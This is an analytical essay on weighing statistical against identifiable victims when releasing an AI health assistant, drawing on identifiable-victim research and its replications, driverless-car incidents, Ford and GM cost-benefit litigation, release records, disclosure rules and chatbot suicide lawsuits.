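The possibility of a hidden fault could reverse this result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model contains a fault that would kill 1,000 people in the first three months, and that the developer would find it during the delay. Releasing at once then adds 50 expected deaths, which makes waiting the best option. Any chance above about 3% would do the same. Lipsitch and colleagues expect people to neglect deaths like these, and a developer that left them out of the calculation would choose the wrong option. The developer could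 reduce the danger by starting with one million users. The fault would kill about 20 of them, and if the developer noticed in time, the other 980 people it would have killed would live.

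## Checking the decision for the pull of named victims

If the developer keeps the health assistant off the market for three months, 37.5 people it would have saved will die, and the news won't identify them. A user who has already died because of its advice may be named and pictured on the news, along with their family. Psychologists call the tendency to do more for a known person than for statistical victims the identifiable victim effect. It was a textbook finding for years, but the evidence for it is now considerably weaker than its reputation suggests.

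### The classic experiments

Jenni and Loewenstein separately tested four differences between the two kinds of victim that might explain the effect: vividness, certainty, whether the accident has already happened, and the share of the endangered group that can be saved. In their first study, 127 people judged pairs of emergencies and safety programmes. In one pair, both programmes would save 25 lives a year, but one would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads and the other would save all 25 of those who die at a single interchange.

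Of the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 44 gave the interchange higher priority and 13 gave it lower priority. The other 41 people saw the programmes side by side, which made it obvious that each would save 25 lives. Even so, 21 of them chose the interchange and three chose the national programme. In a second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport gave higher priority to preventing two of four deaths at one junction than two of 1,700 across the state, but the result was borderline (p < .06).

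Vividness made no reliable difference, though most people would guess that it is the cause. Participants were no keener to rescue a young secretary driving to see her parents than an anonymous crash victim. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the main cause was the share of the group saved, but conceded that a programme may simply sound more effective if it ends all the deaths at one place.

If they are right, whoever writes the briefing can change the decision by choosing the denominator. The deaths from the drug interaction can accurately be described as 20 of the assistant's 50 million users, 20 of the 200,000 who take both drugs, or 20 of the 20 who received a fatal answer about them. The 200,000 figure belongs in the briefing because it shows how much danger each person faces beforehand, and concentrated risk is a legitimate reason for extra care. The 20-out-of-20 figure only describes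 the people who died, after the event.

Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportions fully explained the pull of identified victims. They gave students $10 each, had half of them lose it by drawing cards, and let the others share their money with a loser they would never meet. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The number told givers nothing about the person, yet they gave $3.42 on average when they drew it first and $2.12 when they drew it afterwards. The researchers then asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate toward a house for a poor family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family from a list and $2.33 if it was about to choose, though neither group learned which family would get the house.

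*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the experiment most relevant to a company that wants to correct its own bias. The researchers paid 121 people $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a hunger charity. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture, while others read statistics about millions of hungry people. Half of each group had first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

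| Average gift | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistical victims | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson almost closed the gap by halving gifts to Rokia, while gifts to the statistical victims barely changed. In a follow-up with 99 people, it made no difference whether the lesson described the bias as giving "less" to statistical victims or "more" to named ones. In a version without the lesson, with another 159 people, Rokia received $2.38 when presented alone and $1.43 when presented with the statistics. In a final study, people who did arithmetic problems beforehand gave less to Rokia than people who answered questions about feelings, but gifts to the statistical victims were again unaffected.

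Small and colleagues point out that none of this shows which amount was right. People were inconsistent, but they could become consistent by caring less about everyone. Managers whose company trained them to distrust their sympathy might likewise do less for the family on the news and no more for the 37.5 statistical victims.

### The evidence against the effect

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from this research in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between identifying victims and giving was r = .05, on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that identification explained a quarter of one per cent of the variation in giving. The correlation was larger for a single identified victim (r = .10) and slightly negative for identified groups.

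Even that average may be too high, because journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a method that allows for this and got an average of r = .002, close to the .004 found in one of the largest studies in the set, which had 12,802 participants. They also reran the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 Americans and found no effect.

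A second replication tested a well-known 2005 result from Kogut and Ritov, that identifying victims raises giving only when there is one victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants read about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug, with or without names, ages and photographs. They offered about the same amount in each condition, roughly $3 of an imaginary $5. The sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one.

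Both replications asked about hypothetical money, whereas Small and colleagues gave people five real dollar bills. The replications are also not quite independent, because Gilad Feldman worked on both. But hypothetical money cannot explain the result of the reanalysis, which included studies of real donations.

Lee and Feeley excluded both Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments, which measured priorities instead of donations, and Small and Loewenstein's, which they judged not to involve real victims. Neither the reanalysis nor the two replications tested the findings about proportions and about victims who have already been determined, so those findings still rest on small, old samples. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, provides stronger support for a related finding, that help tends to fall as the number of victims rises. This tendency is a problem for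 a developer who expects 50 victims, whether or not anyone knows their names.

A photograph and a name, by themselves, probably have very little effect on how much an ordinary person gives. The description of the group's size may matter more.

### From donors to institutions

The weak effect on donations doesn't show that institutions are impartial. Unlike a stranger deciding what to do with $5, a regulator or a company's safety board decides in public and may have to face the victim's family. Reporters can interview a named victim's widow, her lawyer can sue, and a legislator can invite her to testify. Any of these could give named victims extra influence over an institution even if nobody in it felt more sympathy for them.

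Writers on the subject often cite Jessica McClure as evidence of a bias toward named victims. She was a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987, and her family received more than $700,000. But her case isn't good evidence of bias, because she is famous for how unusual the response was, and nobody counts the named children whose appeals raised almost nothing. A proper test would compare how the authorities responded to similar accidents with and without a publicly known victim. That is hard to arrange, because the accidents that produce a well-known victim also tend to be more serious or better documented.

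Public concern is one source of the pressure, and there is some evidence about what raises it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Stories about one victim raised their concern more than statistics did, and the difference was associated with how vivid readers found the story. This seems to conflict with Jenni and Loewenstein's finding on vividness, although worrying about a technology differs from wanting to spend money on a rescue. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone would have made a different decision.

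The pull of a named victim can also do good. Small and colleagues suggest that sympathy for one person may bring in money that nobody would otherwise have given. Similarly, a single death may persuade a company to fix a fault that endangers thousands of users.

### Cruise and KitKat

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

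Most reports never gave the woman's name, and the authorities had two better reasons to act than sympathy for her, though their decision looks at first like one victim outweighing a whole industry's statistics. The accident had exposed a fault in the software, which misjudged what kind of collision had happened and so carried out a manoeuvre that was right after a minor bump but terrible with a person under the car. Every car with that software could have done the same, and Cruise recalled 950 of them to change the software.

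The other reason was candour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had not at first told it about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play regulators the full video over bad internet connections and had not mentioned what it showed. In 2024 the company admitted giving a federal regulator a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Even without sympathy for the victim, a regulator that catches a company hiding one injury has good reason to distrust its other figures, including any that show its cars to be safer than human drivers.

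In the other case, on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District and was well known locally. Neighbours built a shrine. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for each county's voters to decide whether to allow driverless cars. More than 40 people had died on the city's roads the year before, and probably few residents could have named one of them.

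The pull of a known victim is more plausible in this case, though the death also provided some evidence about the cars. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Security footage that emerged later showed a woman crouching beside the car before it moved, trying to coax the cat out. People can reasonably ask whether the cars can detect a living thing beneath them, since next time it might be a toddler. Waymo kept its permits after the cat's death.

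The company lost some goodwill after the accident with a named, popular victim, while the accident with a largely anonymous victim ended a business. The cases differ in too many ways to prove much (only one of the victims was human, for example), but they fit the idea that regulators respond mainly to faults and to dishonesty.

Two other Waymo cases support the same conclusion. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, mostly in Austin, Texas. The federal road safety regulator had been investigating even though no child had been hurt. The following month a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the regulator opened another investigation. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under six, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14.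 If that is correct, the collision is evidence in the car's favour, but it was still sensible to investigate whether it was.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

The public also demands a high standard of safety before there is any victim to feel sorry for. In a 2019 survey in China, Liu, Yang and Xu found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found that many people would not use the cars unless they were extremely safe. They attributed this to people trusting an algorithm less than a human who does the same job, and to most drivers thinking they are better than average.

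Suppose a self-driving car has 20% fewer crashes than the average driver, and a woman believes that she has 40% fewer. By her own reckoning, switching to the car would raise her risk by a third:

0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33

She may be right, because the average includes drunk, sleepy and very young drivers, and a sober, experienced driver can fairly expect to be safer than that. But most drivers cannot be safer than the typical driver, and Shariff and colleagues found it very hard to change people's belief that they are.

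Her reasoning applies to whether she should ride in the car, but it is a poor guide to whether the government should allow it. A pedestrian is exposed to everyone's driving, so his safety depends on which drivers the cars will replace. A regulator that required the cars to satisfy people who overrate their own driving would leave the drunk drivers on the road for longer.

Later work suggests that people also judge self-driving cars harshly when somebody else is at fault. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that people held the maker of a self-driving car more liable for such a crash than they would a human driver, apparently because the unusual car draws their attention and they imagine how the crash might have gone without it. This would apply to the Cruise accident, which a human driver started. A strong public reaction to an AI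 accident may therefore come from the machine's novelty and have little to do with the victim.

### Language models as reviewers

If a company asks a language model to review its decision, the model may also favor identified victims. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of the Rokia experiment on 16 models in nearly 52,000 trials. In the basic version, the models gave an average of $4.06 out of $5 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical ones, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

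Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect, but the comparison mixes two scales. The human figure for a single victim, .10, is a correlation, and converting it gives

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.2 / √0.99 ≈ 0.20

so the models were about as biased as the people in the published studies. If Maier and colleagues are right that publication bias produced most of the human effect, the models may have a bias that people mostly lack. They could have learned it from charity appeals and news stories, which are full of named victims.

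The models also varied widely around the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 strongly favoured the identified victim (d = 1.56), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured the statistical ones (d = −0.85). Two models gave the full $5 every time. Newer models have replaced many of the 16, so a developer would have to test the model it plans to use.

The number of victims also had the wrong effect. In another of Raiyan's experiments, the models gave an average of $3.29 when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million.

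Several obvious remedies failed. Explaining the bias to the models left gifts to the named victim unchanged and reduced gifts to the others, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54. Asking them to think step by step raised the effect from d = 0.15 to 0.41. Raiyan suspects that the models use the extra steps to build an emotional case, but has not analysed their reasoning to check. Only telling them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed the effect (d = −0.05).

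That instruction works partly by specifying which moral theory the model should apply. A model that considers only lives per dollar would ignore the special claim of 200,000 people who face a much higher risk than everyone else, so the developer would have to account for that claim separately.

Giving away $5 is also quite different from judging a safety case. The closest test of models in a judging role is *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), which found that models rated people's moral character more highly if those people had been victims. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, close to the human figure, to 1.9 points. This bias is related, but the test compared victims with non-victims and did not measure responses to statistical victims.

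### A procedure for checking

Suppose a user called Helen Marsh has died after the unrepaired assistant told her to rest, and her family is on television. Her death came from one of the scattered errors that the developer's estimate already included. The managers propose to withdraw the assistant for three months. By that estimate, this would prevent 12.5 deaths but lead to 37.5 others.

They should begin by writing down the statistics and Helen's story side by side. The statistics are the 50 deaths caused and 150 prevented in a year, and the size of the exposed group. The story should include what can be learned from it apart from her identity: whether there is a new fault, how many users it could reach, and whether the company has told the truth about it. In the Cruise accident, all of these facts would have been alarming even without the victim's name.

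The people harmed by delay need the same treatment. Nobody can interview them, so the managers will have to invent a victim and clearly label the story as invented. The victim could be a man with a tight chest at two in the morning who would have gone to hospital if the assistant had been there to tell him to. His story should be as long and detailed as Helen's. Since the assistant saves three people for each one it kills, there is even a case for writing three such stories.

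The managers then swap the names, imagining that Helen is on television thanking the company for sending her to hospital in time and that the user who died is someone nobody has heard of. If they would no longer withdraw the assistant, they were deciding because of her fame. If they still would, they should be able to say why, and "engineers have found the same error in thousands of conversations" would be a good reason. The swap must keep the risks the same. If they exchange Helen for someone in a group with a hundred times her risk, the decision may rightly change because the case is different.

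A second swap replaces Helen with a foreigner. Majumder and colleagues found no benefit from naming the victim, but their participants offered noticeably less to sick children described as Russian than to those described as American (d = −0.24). Raiyan's models likewise gave $4.08 to identified victims in places such as the United States and $3.80 to those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. A bias against foreigners may be the most useful thing the swap can reveal, especially for a company whose managers all live in one country but whose users live in several.

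Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure:

| Step | Tests on people | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Show the person and the numbers together | Small and colleagues: gifts to the named child fell from $2.38 to $1.43 | Raiyan: when splitting $5, models still gave the named child $2.47 and the statistical fund $1.28 |
| Explain the bias first | Small and colleagues: the gap closed, but only because the named child got less | Raiyan: the gap widened |
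| Reason about numbers or cost-effectiveness | Small and colleagues: arithmetic lowered gifts to the named child | Raiyan: the gap disappeared |
| Include people harmed by delay | No direct test | No direct test |
| Swap the names | No direct test as a remedy | No direct test as a remedy |

The results for people all come from one set of experiments, whose main finding Maier and colleagues could not reproduce. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021), which reports ten studies with 9,187 participants, gives more encouraging evidence for comparing cases directly. People who had to weigh two medical projects against each other did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones, but they did prefer saving fewer lives now to saving more in the future. For a developer considering delay, that preference may be more dangerous than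 a preference for identified victims, and it would affect the decision even if Helen's name had never come out.

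## Recording the decision and its reasons

Managers who compare Helen Marsh's story with the statistics have to put both in writing. Without a written estimate, nobody can check the arithmetic, object to it or notice later that it was wrong. But if Helen's family sues, their lawyer may obtain the document and tell a jury that the company expected 50 people to die and went ahead anyway. Even if the estimate does not legally count as knowledge, it can sound terrible to jurors. American carmakers faced this problem decades before AI companies did, and some seem to have responded by writing less down.

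### The Ford Pinto memo

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million before the case reached the California Court of Appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

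The case is famous for a Ford memo that Mother Jones printed in *11 vs burn death* (1977). Ford had compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks:

Benefits: (180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 serious burns × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) ≈ $49.5 million

Costs: 12,500,000 vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the American law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that most of the popular story that Ford let 180 Pinto owners burn to death to save $11 a car is wrong. The story comes from a memo Ford wrote in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years. Ford prepared it for the federal road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on leaks when a car rolls over, not when another car hits it from behind. The 180 deaths were among the 12.5 million vehicles that all manufacturers sold in America in a year, not in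 Pintos alone.

The $200,000 per death was still far too low. Ford took that figure from the regulator, which had calculated it mainly from lost earnings. With the other figures unchanged, the repair would have been worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death, or roughly $5 million at 2025 prices.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) writes that Grimshaw's lawyers used the memo in court to make Ford look callous. According to Schwartz, the judge did not let them use it to support punitive damages. If Schwartz is right, the memo cannot explain the $125 million punitive award.

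The evidence the Court of Appeal did rely on was worse for Ford. Crash tests at 21 miles an hour had punctured the Pinto's fuel tank, and the results had reached the executives who approved the car. In April 1971 managers discussed a report that Ford would save $20.9 million by postponing repairs to its fuel systems until 1976. Protecting the tanks would have cost $4 to $8 a car. The report, as the court described it, was about money and left out the deaths, and that omission did not protect Ford.

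Schwartz thought part of the popular story was true. A set of improvements costing about $9 a car would have made the Pinto safer, and Ford plausibly rejected them because of the cost, knowing that more people might die. He also warned against treating the court's opinion as a neutral history, since the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw. For example, they wrote that the other car was going 28 to 37 miles an hour at impact, while Ford had argued that it was going over 50, too fast for even the best fuel system of the time.

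### The General Motors verdict

General Motors had a similar document, a 1973 memo in which one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, valued deaths in fuel fires at $200,000 each and calculated that preventing them was worth about $2.20 per new car. Ivey added that a human death was "really beyond value, subjectively", but this did not help the company when a jury saw the memo.

A speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire badly burned Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend, but all six survived. Their lawyers argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank somewhere safer for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror, Carl Vangelisti, told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

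Viscusi blames the price Ivey put on a death, not the decision to price deaths at all. He calculates that at $7 million per death, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car, so GM should have moved the tank. That calculation compares a price from 2000 with one from 1973. After adjusting for inflation, the benefit is about $20 a car, which is still more than twice the cost if the lawyers' $8.59 is also in 1970s prices. A properly priced analysis might therefore have prevented both the burns and the lawsuit.

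Judges often reduce awards of this size. An appeals court threw out $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle to improve. But even awards that don't survive can influence companies. Reason's *Courting Stupidity* (2003) points out that lawyers consider the possibility of an extreme verdict when they negotiate settlements.

### Testing jurors' reactions

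Real verdicts can't show whether a company would have done better without a risk analysis, because no two trials are alike. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave almost 500 adults who were eligible for jury service different versions of one invented case. A carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a better electrical system, at $400 a vehicle, but did not. Courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected its design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002) published the results of a follow-up with another 206 people, which supplied the last two rows here:

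| The company's analysis | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each death at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each death at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did one, but the company never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Done, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

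The carmaker that used the regulator's own figure followed the method an economist would recommend. It valued ten deaths at $3 million each, and the $30 million total was less than the $40 million repair. Yet the median award against it was ten times that against the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Jurors who wanted the company to take safety more seriously had to choose a figure well above the one it already used.

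At today's official value of about $14 million per life, preventing the same ten deaths would be worth $140 million, and the carmaker would have been wrong to reject the repair. The experiment therefore cannot show how jurors would treat a company that used the current figure and acted on the result. Viscusi thinks a higher value might make the company look more responsible, or might only give jurors a higher number on which to anchor their awards.

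The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the results but disputed the explanation. Viscusi had attributed the results partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun objected that all the participants knew about the accident, so hindsight could not explain why some groups were harsher. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. The groups were given different reasons for the company's decision to leave the car as it was. Participants may have understood the company's reason and thought it a bad one, which would be a disagreement about values rather than a mistake.

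The distinction matters because only a mistake is a good reason to take the decision away from juries. Viscusi would prefer judges to make more of these decisions, and reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors than jurors. MacCoun doubted that judges are less prone to hindsight bias. Other researchers had found the bias in professional judges, and the comparisons used individual jurors, though deliberating groups are somewhat less susceptible. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that Viscusi's related work with Reid Hastie failed to make the case for reform. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, called his description of their work "confusing and incorrect". Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, notes that ExxonMobil partly sponsored the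 wider programme of jury research while fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill. The sponsorship is a reason to want independent replications, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Ten deaths or one in a million

Jurors may also react to how a company words its estimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines two companies, each with ten million customers. Company A knows that its product will kill ten people, while Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Either could remove the danger for $100 million.

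The expected number of deaths is ten for both companies, but Sunstein predicted, without testing it, that people would punish Company A more severely. He suggests that people follow a rule against knowingly causing death. The rule works well in daily life, but applying it would mean condemning almost any large business that calculates how many deaths it will cause. Company B has the same information as Company A but has not written down the calculation.

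A lawyer might therefore advise the health assistant's developer to write "one in a million per user" and leave out "50 deaths a year". Both figures are accurate, and a useful record needs both, even though the second is easier to quote against the company. A manager who sees only the risk per user may not realise that a safeguard is worth millions of dollars, and one who sees only the number of deaths may not realise how small each user's risk is.

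### Companies that stop writing things down

Viscusi argues that carmakers learned from the verdicts to avoid such analyses altogether. His main evidence is GM's faulty ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. By 2007 GM had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that anyone had compared that cost with the expected deaths. Preventing even the 13 deaths GM first counted would have been worth $118 million at the official 2014 value of $9.1 million per death. Preventing the 124 deaths eventually counted would have been worth more than $1.1 billion.

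A GM memo also told staff to avoid "judgment words", including "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "you're toast". Officials classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience. According to investigators GM hired, people in meetings would nod in agreement that somebody should act, with no intention of acting themselves.

This is good evidence that GM discouraged frank writing about danger, but weaker evidence that it did so because of juries. Viscusi acknowledges that the causal link is unknown. There may also be analyses that no outsider has seen. GM had another motive for avoiding the word "defect", because American law gives a carmaker five days to notify the regulator once it has identified a safety defect. Protecting companies from juries would not remove that motive.

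GM paid large settlements and forfeited $900 million to the federal government despite its silence. That silence may have made the disaster worse, because an engineer who cannot write "this could kill someone" will find it hard to persuade managers to pay for a repair.

### Whether the law should protect the analysis

Viscusi's remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets set conditions. A company would qualify if it followed federal procedures for analysing regulations and used the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present it in its defence, but victims could not use it as evidence against the company. If the feature was worth its cost and the company still left it out, the analysis would not be protected. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses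 with a regulator, which would review and approve them.

This approach is attractive for the health assistant because its developer could write down 50 deaths without worrying that the number alone would cost it a large sum, and would have a strong reason to install every safeguard that passed the test.

However, the developer would still supply the forecast. If it predicted that the thousand nurses would prevent seven deaths a year instead of 20, the nurses would fail the test and the analysis would protect the developer. An outsider would struggle to prove that the lower number was dishonest. The family of someone the nurses would have saved could not even raise the analysis unless the developer did so first.

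MacCoun's argument also counts against the proposal. If jurors are expressing a value when they punish a company for trading lives against money, a safe harbour would replace their judgment with that of economists. In *Risk, Everyday Intuitions, and the Institutional Value of Tort Law*, Persad criticises cost-benefit analysis on related grounds, drawing on moral theories that don't judge acts only by their total consequences. Defenders can answer that juries would still hear about the product, the injury and the rejected repair. A reviewer of Viscusi's later book, writing for the Cato Institute, expects trial lawyers to block any such law.

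American hospitals have a narrower protection. Under a 2005 federal law, courts generally cannot make a hospital hand over safety analyses that it prepares for an approved patient safety organisation, but patients' own medical records remain available. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's discussion of costs and prices while leaving its test results, complaints and conversation logs open to the families. It should also require the developer to file the forecast with an outside body before release, when nobody knows which number will suit the developer later. This would remove much of the opportunity for manipulation, and such a law seems better than Viscusi's basic version.

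### What a release record should contain

No such law protects AI developers today, so the health assistant's managers have to write a record that is useful now and defensible later. Suppose they choose to exclude the people taking both drugs for three months and admit them after the repair. Their record for the first year might look like this:

| Entry | What the managers write |
|---|---|
| Deaths caused | 22.5, with a range of about 2 to 225 because the forecast could be wrong tenfold either way |
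| Deaths prevented | About 150, with a range of 30 to 300 because earlier treatment might raise survival by anything from 1 to 10 percentage points |
| Baseline | The same people with no AI; if four in five would otherwise use an equally good and equally dangerous rival, both totals fall by four fifths |
| Groups at higher risk | 200,000 people taking both drugs, who would each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk without the repair |
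| Alternatives rejected | Release unrepaired (100 net lives saved), wait (97.5), release to everyone and then repair (122.5); the chosen option saves about 127 |
| Person responsible | A named executive with the power to withdraw the assistant |
| Evidence that would reverse the decision | Five deaths reported among current users in the first three months, or a fatal answer about the two drugs after the repair |

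The ranges for harm and benefit overlap. If the harm is near the top of its range and the benefit near the bottom, the assistant will kill far more people than it saves. Managers may want to leave this possibility out of the record, but including it helps them decide where to spend money on better evidence. A jury would also probably forgive an honest range more readily than a confident number that turned out to be wrong.

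The threshold of five reported deaths comes from the estimate. With the high-risk group excluded, the assistant is expected to cause about 7.5 deaths in three months. If the developer expects to hear about one in five of them, it should receive 1.5 reports on average. If the estimate is right, the chance of receiving five or more is only about 2%. Setting the threshold in advance prevents managers from deciding after the fifth report that they had always intended a higher one.

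The list of rejected alternatives may be the best legal protection in the record. Viscusi's participants were least inclined to punish the hypothetical carmaker that could point to safety improvements from its other studies and to changes that might save more lives for less money. A developer is in a similar position if it can show that it chose the option saving the most lives, but is closer to Ford's position in 1971 if it recorded only the cost of the repairs it rejected.

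The managers should date the record, include any colleague's objections, and add later corrections without deleting the original. They should use words such as "death" and "fault" where those are accurate. Legal privilege covers legal advice, not ordinary business decisions, so sending everything through the company's lawyers may not keep it confidential. Doing so could also keep the estimate from the engineers who need it.

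### What developers disclose now

Developers usually publish a system card that describes a major model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included scores on health questions, and a later addendum covered conversations about suicide and emotional distress. Neither estimated how many users the model would harm, and readers cannot calculate that number from error rates on deliberately hard tests.

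California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The Act's definition of catastrophe excludes scattered deaths, so the report could omit every death in the health assistant's record. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include a death after a model escapes its developer's control, but not a death from wrong medical advice.

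The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a release record. Companies that sign it must tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how they made the decision. These requirements match several of the entries the health assistant's managers would write. But they apply only to risks the company has identified as systemic, and the Code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The full report also goes to the regulator, not the public. Helen Marsh's family could probably find out whether the developer had tested if its model could help with biological weapons, but not how many deaths like hers it had expected.

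## Acting when particular victims come to light

Helen Marsh's family has brought the developer a saved conversation in which the assistant told her to rest. The developer owes them a prompt investigation, an honest answer and probably compensation. It may also have to change the product, depending on what her death adds to its estimate of the risk. The developer expected about one death a week from scattered errors like this one, so a single report is consistent with that estimate. It should reconsider the release decision if her conversation reveals an unknown fault, or if there are many more such deaths than it expected.

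### How the required response rises

After release, a developer can learn things that no test could have shown. Suppose five families send in conversations containing the same wrong reply about chest pain. Each user's risk may still be tiny, but Simons counts persisting after that kind of notice as one ground for greater blame. The developer should reproduce the error, correct it and search for other people who received the reply.

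Usage data may then show that some users face most of the risk, as with the 200,000 who take both interacting drugs. Those users need a warning or an exclusion straight away, not just a fix in the next version of the model.

A flagged conversation can reveal one person in danger. On the assumptions used earlier, one in ten people who receive a dangerous answer follow it, and one in ten of those die:

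| What the developer knows about a user | Chance that the assistant will kill her | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Routine testing and repair |
| She takes both drugs | 1 in 10,000 a year | Warn her, or exclude her until the repair |
| She has received a dangerous answer | 1 in 100 | Send her a correction immediately |
| She says she has followed it | 1 in 10 | Urge her to get emergency help, and have a person follow up |

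If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, about 5,000 users a year are in the third row. They have been put in danger by chance, but nobody will know who they are unless the developer looks. The developer can send them all a correction only if it has kept their conversations, so deleting conversations immediately protects users' privacy but makes them somewhat less safe.

### The chatbot death cases

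The first prominent lawsuit over a death blamed on a chatbot ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the founders knew of the dangers before launch, having left Google after it declined to release a similar chatbot they had built. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech.

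In January, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle with several families. The agreement covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

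Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company's software recorded his decline for months, flagging 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet they say OpenAI never stopped a conversation. The last image he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk. If these figures are right, scoring each message separately missed the danger when it was greatest, while counting the flags on his account could have alerted a human reviewer weeks earlier.

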